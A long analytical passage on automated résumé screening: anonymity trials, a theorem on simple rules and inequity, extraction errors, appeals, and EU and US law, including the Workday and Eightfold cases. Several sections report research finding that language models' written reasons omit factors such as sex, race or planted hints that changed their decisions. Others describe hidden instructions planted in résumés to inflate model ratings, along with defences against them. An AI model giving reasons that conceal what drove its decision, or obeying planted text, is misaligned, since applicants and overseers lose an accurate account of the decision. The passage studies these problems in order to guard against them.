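Anonymity worked better in Gothenburg, Sweden, where parts of the city administration used it between 2004 and 2006. *Anonymous job applications in Europe* summarises the evaluation by Åslund and Nordström Skans, who compared changes over time instead of assigning offices at random. Women and applicants of non-Western origin became more likely to get an interview. Women also got more job offers, but applicants of non-Western origin didn't, perhaps because the managers who interviewed them could then see their origin, which the form had hidden.

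Names can also matter when evaluators read a long document. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) describes a test at an academic conference. Hiding authors' names nearly eliminated the gap in acceptance rates between students and more senior researchers, and reviewers could still pick out good papers. The gap between men and women didn't change significantly.

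IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* concludes that anonymity can reduce discrimination only where there is a lot of it, and may merely postpone it to a later stage. Hiding a name removes its effect on the rating, whether that effect hurt or helped the applicant. In Gothenburg some readers had probably been marking applicants down, while the French volunteers seem to have been making allowances. An employer should therefore find out which way its rater is biased before hiding anything. This applies to language models too, since several newer ones slightly favour women and Black applicants when given a name.

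### How a simpler rule can lose both accuracy and equity

The trials hid details about a person's identity, but a short schema also drops facts about ability. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that, under certain conditions, omitting such facts both reduces accuracy and harms a disadvantaged group.

In their model, each applicant has a list of features *x* and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. The value *f* of an applicant, such as the chance of success, depends only on the features:

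*f*(*x*, A) = *f*(*x*, D).

Group D is disadvantaged because fewer of its members have the valuable features. If μ is the share of the population with a given set of features and group, then whenever *f*(*x*) > *f*(*x*′),

μ(*x*, A) / μ(*x*, D) > μ(*x*′, A) / μ(*x*′, D).

A's share of applicants rises with each step up in value. A simple rule sorts applicants into categories by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, then assigns everyone in a category that category's true average value. Short checklists and small decision trees work like this. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by the average value of the people it admits, which they call efficiency, and by the share of those people who come from D, which they call equity.

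Their main theorem is that every simple rule has a better alternative. The alternative does at least as well on both measures however many people the institution admits, and strictly better on both for some number of people admitted.

One of their examples is a college that stops reading application essays. Suppose it has 100 applicants from each group, all with the same grades. Sixty from A and 30 from D wrote strong essays. Applicants with strong essays have a 0.9 chance of success, and the others 0.5. The table shows four ways to fill 30 places.

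| Rule | Average chance of success | Share from D, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays, choose at random | 0.68 | 50 |
| Ignore essays, prefer group A | 0.74 | 0 |
| Read all essays, choose at random among the strong ones | 0.90 | 33 |
| Read all essays, take strong ones from D first | 0.90 | 100 |

The last rule does better than a random choice on both measures, as the theorem guarantees. The second rule illustrates the other result. A college that ignores essays but wants successful students gains by preferring group A, because membership in A is now evidence of a strong essay. If the college read the essays, knowing an applicant's group wouldn't improve its estimate of their chances, so it wouldn't have this reason to discriminate.

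The third row matters most for the choice between full documents and extracts. Reading everyone's essays and treating equal essays equally raises the success rate but lowers the share from D from half to a third. The theorem guarantees only that some fuller rule is better on both measures. That rule may have to favour D among equally strong applicants, and the law may forbid employers to do this on the basis of race or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that the groups need not be protected ones, and that some institutions already consider disadvantages such as coming from a poor area.

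Their results don't apply to every omission. Dropping a feature that has no bearing on success doesn't count as simplification in their sense, so the hospital group can ignore Elena's choir without harm. The assumption that group membership has no effect of its own also fails if the measure of success is biased, for instance because supervisors give foreign staff lower marks for the same work.

It isn't enough for D to be worse off on average, either. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example where A's average value is 0.182 and D's is 0.174, but D has more members at the very top. A very important feature is more common in A, and a less important one is more common in D. If a rule ignores the less important feature, D has the higher average both among people with the important feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among people without it (0.05 against 0.047). Using group membership would then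 help D, and a simple rule that does so has no alternative that is better on both measures.

The proof doesn't cover weighted sums because they don't sort people into categories and average them. It is an open question whether a similar result holds for them, which matters because extracted fields are usually combined with a weighted sum. The model also assumes that the fuller rule reads every feature correctly, which a language model reading an essay may not do.

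### Whose careers fit the fields

A schema with very few fields makes information about a person's group more valuable to the employer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show this with a job that requires at least two of three skills. Suppose applicants come from two groups of equal size, A and D, and the employer takes half of all applicants. Members of A have a 90 percent chance of having each skill, and members of D have a 10 percent chance. If the employer can check only one skill and takes everyone who has it, 91 percent of those it selects will be qualified. If it ignores skills and takes everyone in A, 97.2 percent will be. These probabilities are extreme. An employer that records all three skills can see who is qualified, so it gains nothing from knowing the group.

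The choice of fields therefore matters as much as their number. The person who chooses them may work for the hospital group or its software supplier, and will probably start from the careers of people the group already employs. Such a schema suits applicants with an unbroken series of formal jobs and a local degree, but it omits information that would have counted in other applicants' favour.

| Part of a person's life | What a narrow field records | What a wider field could record |
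|---|---|---|
| Two years caring for a parent | 24 months since last job | Months away from work, with an optional reason |
| A five-year foreign diploma | Bachelor's, or "other" | Years of study, subject, and the level an official body assigns it |
| Keeping the stock records of a family shop | No relevant employer | Tasks done, for how long, paid or unpaid, and who can confirm them |

Wider fields can also create problems, because a reason for a gap may reveal a disability or suggest that the applicant is a woman. If gaps turn out not to predict performance, the hospital group could avoid the problem by dropping the gap field. There is a little evidence that some employers already disregard gaps. Agan and Starr found that a one-year gap had no significant effect on callbacks in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), the working-paper version of their experiment.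 Their applicants were young men seeking entry-level work, so the result may not hold for a two-year gap in an analyst's career.

Even well-chosen fields are unfair if the extractor fills them in less accurately for some people. There seems to be little published evidence on whether extractors do this. A foreign name alone may not cause many errors, since the facts in Nghiem and colleagues' summaries changed little when the name changed. Errors are more likely to come from unfamiliar material, such as a diploma with no local equivalent, a translated job title, or a résumé in another country's format.

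Small differences in extraction accuracy can exclude many qualified people. Suppose a shortlist requires three skills, and the extractor misses 4 percent of the skills described in local résumés and 12 percent of those described in foreign ones. If the misses are independent, all three skills will appear in the extracts of 88 percent of qualified local applicants (0.96³), but only 68 percent of qualified foreign applicants (0.88³). The scoring rule treats identical extracts identically, so auditing the rule alone would not reveal this disparity.

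To find out whether the extractor misses more in foreign résumés than in local ones, the employer can have people who know the relevant education systems fill in the same fields by hand for a sample of each, then compare how much the extractor missed in each group. The employer doesn't need to ask anyone's ethnicity, because the résumé already shows the country of the diploma.

### When the rater can't tell who belongs to which group

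A fixed formula that receives only closed fields uses neither names nor beliefs about race. If none of its fields hints at the group, hiding criminal records puts everyone at 0.72, as in the last column of the first table. Members of B without a record still lose, but no more than anyone else without one. The rise in the racial gap that Agan and Starr measured depended on employers seeing applicants' names, so it shouldn't occur in such a system.

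Few real extracts are that clean, though. "Degree from this country: No" separates Elena from most local applicants, and a formula fitted to past hiring outcomes will give that field whatever weight improves its predictions. If the schema leaves out a skill that foreign graduates less often have, the field can act as a proxy for it and count against every foreign graduate, including those who have the skill. A language model that rates the extract may also apply its own associations with foreign degrees. The hospital group could replace the field with a direct measure of what it was meant to indicate, such as knowledge of local medicines regulations.

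A rater that doesn't know an applicant's group, however, can't make the allowances that the French recruiters made. A formula that subtracts two points for a long gap will subtract them from Elena whatever the reason for the gap, and more consistently than a recruiter would. Anyone who thinks she deserves an allowance has to write it into the schema or the scoring rule in advance. The loss that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe also doesn't depend on guesses about groups. An applicant whose best evidence has no field in the extract can't get credit for it, even from an unbiased rater. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model can apply to lending and admissions, while the trials of anonymous résumés and the studies of criminal records concern only hiring.

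People usually make the decisions after the shortlist. The manager who interviews Elena will hear her accent and may ask about the two missing years, so the hospital group needs to compare job offers as well as interview invitations across groups. In Gothenburg, counting only invitations would have made anonymity look successful for applicants of non-Western origin.

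## Explaining, checking and appealing a rating

Suppose the hospital group treats foreign and local graduates equally overall but rejects Elena Marin because the extractor misread her diploma. Equal treatment overall doesn't help her. She needs to find out why she was rejected, and someone at the group needs to be able to check the reason and correct the error. How much they can do depends on what the system saved.

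### Recomputing a score from its fields

Say the group scores five criteria from 0 to 4, multiplies each score by a weight, and interviews anyone with at least 25 of the 40 possible points. Elena gets 22.

| Criterion | Weight | Elena's score | Points | Rise in this score alone that would have earned an interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant work | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Demand forecasting | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
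| Degree | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Python | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Supervising people | 1 | 2 | 2 | None (a 4 would bring her total only to 24) |

The last column is the three missing points divided by the weight, rounded up. A clerk can work it out without any AI.

The schema scores a bachelor's degree as a 2 and a master's as a 4. Elena was given a 2, but she has a letter from the official body that compares foreign qualifications, which places her five-year diploma at master's level. Correcting the score raises her degree points from 4 to 8 and her total from 22 to 26, so she gets the interview. The group can then search its records for everyone else with the same diploma and recompute their totals.

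Only the last step is this easy to repeat. A model gave her the 2 for forecasting after reading a passage of prose. One more point there would also have been enough, but no one can tell from the arithmetic whether she deserved it.

### What a free verdict leaves on record

If a model reads the whole résumé and recommends for or against an interview, the group can save the résumé, the prompt, the model's version, its recommendation and its stated reasons. That record keeps everything Elena wrote, including what a schema would have dropped, but it has no separate entry for her degree that someone could correct.

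The group can add the official letter to the résumé and run the model again. A language model may answer differently each time, though, so one changed verdict proves little. Suppose the model recommends Elena in 8 of 20 runs without the letter and in 14 of 20 with it. The difference is 30 percentage points, and its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 20 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.15,

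or 15 points. The letter probably helped, but the size of its effect is very uncertain. With 100 runs of each version the standard error would drop to about 7 points.

Someone also has to guess which change to test, because a résumé can be edited in endless ways. With five scores from 0 to 4, a program can try all 3,125 combinations in an instant. The test also works only while the group can still run the same model. Suppliers withdraw old versions, so an employer that expects appeals a year later needs either a contract that keeps the version available or an open model that it can store itself. An employer with a closed-field system has the same problem if it wants to rerun the extractor.

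### Whether a model's stated reasons match its decision

Sending Elena the model's written reasons would be much simpler. Researchers check such reasons by changing one detail in the input and seeing whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions that detail.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) automated the method. A model identifies the concepts in a question and writes versions of it with one concept changed. The researchers then compare how much each concept affects the answers with how often the explanations mention it. On questions designed to expose stereotypes about people, the explanations sometimes left out a person's social identity even though it had affected the answer. For example, when GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, their sex influenced its choice, but its explanations discussed their other traits.

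Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences without choosing them in advance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, a program proposes details that might affect a model's decisions, varies each one across many cases, and flags those that significantly change decisions without being cited as a justification in the written reasoning. Across hiring, loan and university admission decisions, it flagged sex, race, English proficiency and how formally an applicant wrote. A model could therefore mark Elena down for her stiff English but cite only her experience. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring audit, race and sex likewise never appeared in the models' explanations, even where changing them had changed the decision.

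In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints about the answer into exam questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

These models are all old now, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. An explanation can also leave something out and still be right about the rest. Human recruiters aren't a safe standard either, since the interviewers in Dana and colleagues' study felt they had learned a lot from random answers. Still, an employer shouldn't treat a model's reasons as a record of how it decided. A fixed formula avoids this problem for the total, but if the extractor explains why forecasting got a 2, the employer should be just as cautious about that explanation.

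### Mistakes that a tidy record hides

In spring 2022, a coding error at a credit reporting agency allegedly changed some of the credit scores and other values it sent to third parties for about three weeks. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports that a federal court in Georgia gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement in August 2026. *Jenkins v. Equifax Complaint* (2022), an earlier complaint over what appears to be the same error, identifies the agency as Equifax and alleges that lenders received inaccurate scores for potentially millions of people. A lender could have applied its formula correctly to an inaccurate score and still made the wrong decision, and recomputing the result from that score would have led to the same decision.

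Elena could correct her degree because the group showed her the field and explained what a 2 meant. With only the total of 22, she would have had nothing to dispute. Even if she saw every field, she wouldn't know that the extractor had overlooked her account of the forecasting work, and she couldn't check information that had no field. The group would need to give her the schema as well as her values, and ideally the quoted passage behind each score.

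Few rejected applicants will check their extracts. At the extraction error rate used earlier, about 340 of every 1,000 have at least one wrong value. If one in twenty asks to see the extract, and half of those with an error spot it, the group will hear about eight or nine of these cases. It will hear nothing from people whose errors helped them. An employer that wants to know its extractor's error rate therefore has to compare a random sample of extracts, including those of successful applicants, with the original documents.

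### What European data-protection law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. The article applies to simple sums as well as language models, so using closed fields doesn't exempt the hospital group if it automatically rejects everyone below 25 points.

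Adding a recruiter who approves every result isn't enough either. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who sees only the ten fields would have trouble meeting that standard for Elena.

Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what this means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had explained too little. When she sought to enforce that decision, a second court asked the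 CJEU what the company had to tell her.

The CJEU ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It could do this by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If a company claims a trade secret, an authority or court can examine the material in private and decide what the person may see, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains.

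Elena's table is very close to what the court described. It lists the data used and shows which changes would have got her an interview. With a free verdict, the group could repeat the test with the official letter for a few likely changes and report the results. Forwarding the model's own reasons looks riskier, because the court asked for the procedure *actually applied*, and the experiments above show that stated reasons can omit what mattered. The ruling concerned a credit score, so it is still uncertain how courts will apply it to a language model's verdict on a résumé.

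Elena can also ask the group to correct inaccurate personal data under Article 16. This right applies more clearly to a misread diploma than to a disputed score of 2 for forecasting. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, but that the right to correction doesn't let the candidate improve wrong answers afterwards. By analogy, Elena could have a score corrected if it was based on someone else's résumé, but probably not because she thinks the extractor was harsh.

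### The EU AI Act's delayed duties

The EU AI Act classes as high-risk most systems that filter job applications, assess creditworthiness, decide on admissions or determine eligibility for public benefits. Providers, who develop such a system or put their name on it, must build in automatic logging, manage risks and errors, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers, who use the system, must assign competent people to oversee it. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, and stay aware that they may trust it too much. Providers and deployers must both keep any logs they control for at least six months.

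These duties were due to start in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date for these systems to 2 December 2027 but left the duties on risk management, data and human oversight unchanged, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Some other parts of the Act start later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says the Act will take full effect in 2028. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mostly delayed the rules.

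Article 86 will add a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of the system's output. The right depends on the high-risk classification, so Elena probably can't use it before December 2027.

Under the Act, a system that performs only a narrow procedural task can fall outside the high-risk class. The Act's preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example, so a program that copies Elena's dates into a form might qualify. But the exemption never covers profiling, which includes automated evaluation of someone's performance at work. An extractor that scores her forecasting from 0 to 4 is evaluating her, so its supplier would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

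An overseer needs more from a log than "application processed, score 22". For a closed-field system, a useful log contains the original document, the extractor's version, the fields, the rule and the total. For a free verdict, it contains the document, the full prompt, the model's version and the output of every run.

### American rules on credit and background reports

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires an American lender that turns someone down to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the law, failing to reach a qualifying score isn't a sufficient reason. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must come from factors the system scored. The official commentary suggests identifying them by comparing the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed.

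The law doesn't cover hiring, but the method works for any weighted sum, including Elena's original 22.

| Criterion | Elena's points | Average for people just above the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant work | 9 | 8.7 | +0.3 |
| Demand forecasting | 6 | 7.8 | −1.8 |
| Degree | 4 | 5.4 | −1.4 |
| Python | 1 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Supervising people | 2 | 1.6 | +0.4 |

The main reasons listed in her notice would be forecasting and her degree. The reason about her degree is based on a mistake, and naming it in the notice gives her the chance to object. A lender that used a model's free-form verdict would have to run experiments to find out what caused it before it could write an accurate notice.

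The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 covers consumer reports, which outside agencies compile on people for uses such as credit and employment. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* notes that the definition is broad. An employer needs the applicant's written permission to obtain such a report and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. The agency must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" and must investigate disputed entries.

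Several states are adding rules for AI in hiring. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants about AI use since January 2026. Colorado has replaced its original AI law with narrower notice and disclosure duties that start on 1 January 2027, though a paused lawsuit over the state's rules could resume. California's rules on automated decisions, which include a right to opt out in some cases, start the same day. From October 2027, Connecticut employers that use covered systems will have to tell applicants which categories of personal data the system analyses and how it assesses them. An employer whose system reads only a fixed set of extracted fields already has that list, but one whose system reads full documents could accurately say only that it analyses whatever the applicant chose to write.

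### What the Workday case has decided so far

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a supplier of human-resources software, in February 2023. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. No court has yet ruled on whether they do. The decisions so far concern who can sue and under which laws.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that use its tools, which could make it directly liable. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim. In March 2026 she held that federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants against disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral rule disproportionately excludes one group. In June she ruled that California law could apply to jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its California headquarters.

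The June ruling also concerns a field in Elena's extract. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Workday answers that its technology looks only at job qualifications. "Months since last job: 24" reflects illness if the person spent those months in treatment, even though whoever wrote the schema may have seen it as a qualification. A closed field at least makes the issue easy to find, because a court can read the field's weight in the rule. In a free verdict, a gap could count against people without anyone having written that down.

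On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability, and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday described itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that its customers switch on and configure the features, and that for most of the people who joined, there is "no evidence" that its AI scored them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

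These are one side's arguments, but they show why records matter. A log of each applicant's fields, score and place in the ranking would show whether the tool had rated a given person. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data they had contained no ages. Removing age from the schema protects applicants from a rater that might misuse it, but the employer can't test for age bias unless it keeps ages somewhere the rater can't reach.

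In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that some bias tests Workday ran at its lawyers' direction might be confidential. According to Epstein Becker Green, the plaintiffs can still get the underlying data on how the tools performed. Meanwhile, the federal government has turned against disparate-impact enforcement. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a June 2026 memo, not binding on Judge Lin, in which the Justice Department called the federal guidelines on disparate impact contrary to civil-rights law. It also describes a September reply from 14 state attorneys general, who consider the doctrine valid.

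### When a score might count as a consumer report

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, another supplier of hiring software, in January 2026, in a case that doesn't depend on proving bias. According to their lawyers' page, Outten & Golden's *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, the company gathers personal data on applicants, some of it inaccurate or from unknown sources, and uses it to score their likely success. If the result counts as a consumer report, applicants had the right to know about it, see it and dispute errors. The suit alleges that Eightfold offered none of this.

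Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that Eightfold's platform allegedly labels people "team player" or "introvert". Applicants might want to contest such labels, but the plaintiffs say they would never learn of them. Eightfold denies scraping social media, though Fortune (2026) reports that nobody disputes the 0-to-5 score itself. In its motion to dismiss, Eightfold argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

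A federal judge heard the motion on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by the start of October. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in guidance that the law applies when an algorithm scores job applicants. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance a year later, as Epstein Becker Green notes, but the statute hasn't changed, so the judge will have to interpret it without the bureau's help.

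If the plaintiffs win, a supplier's legal duties will depend heavily on how it builds its extracts. A hospital group that extracts fields from Elena's résumé with its own software would be fairly safe, because the FCRA concerns reports from outside agencies. A supplier that combines her résumé with data from elsewhere is much more likely to be covered. Verification is the best defence against false claims, but a supplier that checks her degree with the university is also assembling information about her from a third party, as background-check companies do, and might take on the same duties. Those duties are a burden, but they would give Elena a copy of the record and a way to dispute it. A closed-field extract suits both purposes, while a dispute over a bare score of 3.2 out of 5 seems harder to investigate.

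### Who answers when several firms supply the parts

Suppose one firm sells the hospital group an extractor, another sells it the ranking software, and both use a language model from a third. Elena deals only with the group, which is usually accountable to her for the rating. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and it stays responsible when a supplier processes the data on its instructions. Likewise, American lenders can't refuse to give reasons on the grounds that another company built the score.

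A company that supplies scores can also be responsible. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision under Article 22 when another company "draws strongly" on it. If the group routinely follows the ranking firm's scores, the firm may also owe Elena an explanation.

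The group can also take on a provider's duties without meaning to. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that companies take on provider-level obligations if they rebrand a system, substantially modify it, or repurpose it for a high-risk use. A group that writes its own schema and prompt and has a general-purpose chatbot score résumés could well fall into the last category.

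| What went wrong | Who is best placed to find it | Whom Elena could pursue |
|---|---|---|
| The schema had no field for her work during the strike | Whoever wrote the schema | The group |
| The extractor recorded her diploma as a bachelor's | The extractor firm, from its logs and the résumé | The group; in the US, perhaps also the firm if its extract is a consumer report |
| The rule penalised gaps due to illness | Whoever set the weight | The group; in the US, also the ranking firm if courts accept the agent theory against Workday |
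| A recruiter approved the rejection without reading her file | The group | The group |

Epstein Becker Green argues that tools which score, rank or filter applicants expose both supplier and employer to discrimination claims, and contrasts them with tools that mechanically apply an employer's own knock-out criteria. A rating that adds up closed fields using a published formula is close to mechanical, so more of the responsibility would probably fall on the group that set the weights. The supplier can't easily deny responsibility for the extractor's 0-to-4 judgements, because those are not mechanical.

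Whether the group can answer an appeal depends on its contracts with suppliers. Some suppliers cap their liability at the subscription fee and state that they don't guarantee the product complies with the law. Epstein Becker Green advises employers to check what data the supplier keeps and for how long, and whether it must cooperate with bias audits. The group should also secure the right to each applicant's completed fields and the extractor's version history. If the extractor firm deletes its logs after a month and Elena appeals in the second month, the group will have her total of 22 but no way to find out how the firm arrived at it.

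## Designs that combine full reading with structured ratings

The hospital group can let a model read everything Elena Marin submits and still keep a record that she can check and dispute. It can have the model return scores with the passages that support them. It can also open full documents only for some applicants, compare a rating of the full text with a rating of the structured fields, or replace résumés with answers to set questions.

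### Scores with quotations attached

An isolated model reads one document and scores it on one criterion at a time. When the criterion is forecasting, the model returns a whole number from 0 to 4 and copies out the sentence that supports the score. A program checks that the number is in range and searches the document for the sentence, ignoring spacing and line breaks. If the sentence is there, the program keeps the score, and a fixed rule adds it to the others. If it isn't, the program reruns the model or sends the case to a person.

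This prevents Elena's text from affecting her rivals' scores, and each score comes with a passage she can dispute. A reviewer can also read five sentences much faster than a whole résumé. But a quotation is prose, so it could contain a planted instruction. The group should therefore show quotations to reviewers and store them in the log, but not pass them to any other model that rates candidates.

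Verifying a quotation shows only that the words are in the document. If an applicant writes "I have never had to build a forecast myself", the words "build a forecast" would pass the check and seem to support a high score. Requiring quotations to be whole sentences would prevent that mistake. Hidden text also passes the check, unless the program searches only the text visible on the page. A score of 0 is harder to check, because usually no passage shows that a skill is missing. If the extractor overlooks Elena's account of her weekly forecast, someone has to read the résumé to notice.

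### How the checks worked on interview answers

Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested such checks on invented interview answers for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. A model wrote answers that showed a skill, described bad practice, or left out information an evaluator would need. It worded each answer three ways.

The simplest method scored three criteria from 1 to 4. It advanced candidates who averaged at least 3, rejected those who averaged 1.5 or below, and left the rest undecided. Another method labelled the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. Alsayed then added a quotation check to those labels. This version rejected a candidate on one confirmed piece of negative evidence, advanced a candidate with confirmed positive evidence on all three criteria, and left the rest undecided. The strictest version also compared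 the three wordings. If they seemed equivalent in content but got different decisions, it marked all three undecided.

The table covers 216 answers that Alsayed held back for the final test, and an earlier set of the same size. Disagreement is the share of decisions that differed from a reference judgement.

| Method | Final test: decided, percent | Final test: disagreement, percent | Earlier set: decided, percent | Earlier set: disagreement, percent |
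|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 71.30 | 1.95 | 66.7 | 6.2 |
| Evidence labels | 92.59 | 4.50 | 91.7 | 13.1 |
| Labels and quotation check | 90.28 | 4.10 | 88.9 | 13.5 |
| Labels, quotation check and wording check | 85.19 | 3.80 | 76.9 | 9.0 |

Models from the same family that wrote the answers produced most of the reference judgements, and no independent expert reviewed them. Disagreement with these judgements is therefore not necessarily a mistake, and agreement may only reflect similarities between the models.

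Using scores alone produced the least disagreement but left 62 of the 216 answers undecided, probably including many of the hard ones. Adding evidence labels settled 46 more answers but introduced six more disagreements. The two extra checks then withdrew 16 decisions, which removed two disagreements. Withdrawing 16 decisions at random would have removed about 0.7 disagreements on average (16 × 9/200), so the checks may have done slightly better than chance, but the numbers are too small to tell.

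Only six of 648 judgements failed the quotation check, and disagreements fell from nine to eight. Seven of the original nine came from answers written to contain too little evidence. In six of those seven, the model advanced a candidate when the reference did not, and five such cases remained after the check. The quoted words were in the answers, but they were weaker evidence than the model's judgements required.

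The wording check gave mixed results. On the earlier set, 11 of the 26 decisions it withdrew disagreed with the reference, compared with the three or four expected by chance. In the final test, ten of the 11 decisions it withdrew had agreed with the reference, all from groups in which two wordings led to an advance and the third was undecided. A real applicant gives only one wording, so an employer would need a model to paraphrase it. That can change the meaning, and the wordings in 25 of the 72 groups in the final test turned out not to be equivalent.

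The "undecided" result may be the most useful part for an employer because it identifies the applicants who need a follow-up question. But the strictest version would mark about 150 of every 1,000 answers as undecided. Alsayed warns that without someone to handle these cases, the system only moves the uncertainty elsewhere.

### Opening the document near the cutoff

Rating everyone from structured fields and reading the full document only where it might change the outcome takes less work than reading every document. In the earlier example, the group interviews anyone with 25 points or more, and Elena has 22, so reading her full document might change whether she gets an interview.

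Suppose totals from a full reading differ from totals based on fields by a random, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance that a full reading would move someone who is *d* points from the cutoff to the other side is

1 − Φ(*d*/2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The chance is 31 percent for an applicant one point away and 7 percent for Elena, who is three points away. If about 50 applicants fall in each one-point step around the cutoff, the fields put roughly 80 people on the wrong side in total.

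| Distance from the cutoff within which the group opens documents | Documents opened | Misplaced applicants found, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 100 | 40 |
| 2 points | 200 | 63 |
| 4 points | 400 | 78 |

The first 100 documents reveal 40 mistakes, but going from 200 to 400 reveals only 15 more. A band of 2 points looks like a reasonable compromise, although it would leave Elena out.

Real extraction errors are often larger than this model allows. Elena lost 4 points through one misread diploma, and an applicant could lose 15 if the extractor skipped a page. Such applicants end up far below the cutoff, where nobody opens their documents, and so do applicants whose best evidence doesn't fit any field in the extract. The group can read a random sample of low-rated documents to estimate how often this happens, but most of the people affected will stay rejected.

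Manipulated ratings are likely to be far from the cutoff too. A hidden instruction that adds 40 points to a rating puts the applicant well above the band. The group should therefore open the documents of everyone it is about to select, as well as those of applicants just below the line. This is practical for an employer with ten interview places.

The group also has to limit what this second reading can change. If a model reads the résumé and issues a new verdict, planted text could influence it again, and a small influence is enough to change the result for these applicants. If a manager reads it, Elena's stiff English and foreign university may affect the result. It's safer to let the reader correct a field or record a specific fact that someone can check, and then recompute the total.

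### Comparing a rating of the text with a rating of the fields

The group can also rate everyone twice. A model reads the full résumé and gives a total out of 40, while a fixed rule adds up the fields. If the two totals differ by more than, say, 4 points, a person reviews the case.

The text rating doesn't have to count towards the result. If the result is based on the fields unless a reviewer steps in, an applicant who manipulates only the text rater can do no more than draw the attention of a reviewer, who may find the planted line.

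The direction of the difference helps the reviewer know what to look for. If the text rating is higher, Elena may have described something valuable that has no field, such as rerouting the vans, or her polished prose may have raised the rating. If the rating from the fields is higher, awkward English may have lowered the text rating, or the extractor may have recorded something the résumé doesn't support.

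Comparison works only if the two ratings make different mistakes. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of their errors and ρ the correlation between the errors. The difference between the ratings then has a standard deviation of

√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

If both errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and are independent, the difference between the ratings has a standard deviation of 2.8 points and exceeds the 4-point limit for about 16 percent of applicants. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference drops to 1.3 points, and only about 0.2 percent of applicants exceed the limit. The system then looks very consistent even though each rating is as inaccurate as before.

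A single model used for both ratings is likely to make the same errors in each, and a hidden instruction could raise both totals to 40. Using different models may produce too many disagreements, since three of the models that Mu and colleagues tested seldom all agreed. Neither arrangement catches a falsely claimed skill, because both ratings take it from the same résumé. If the structured fields come from a university or a former employer instead, a large gap between the ratings can show that the applicant has exaggerated.

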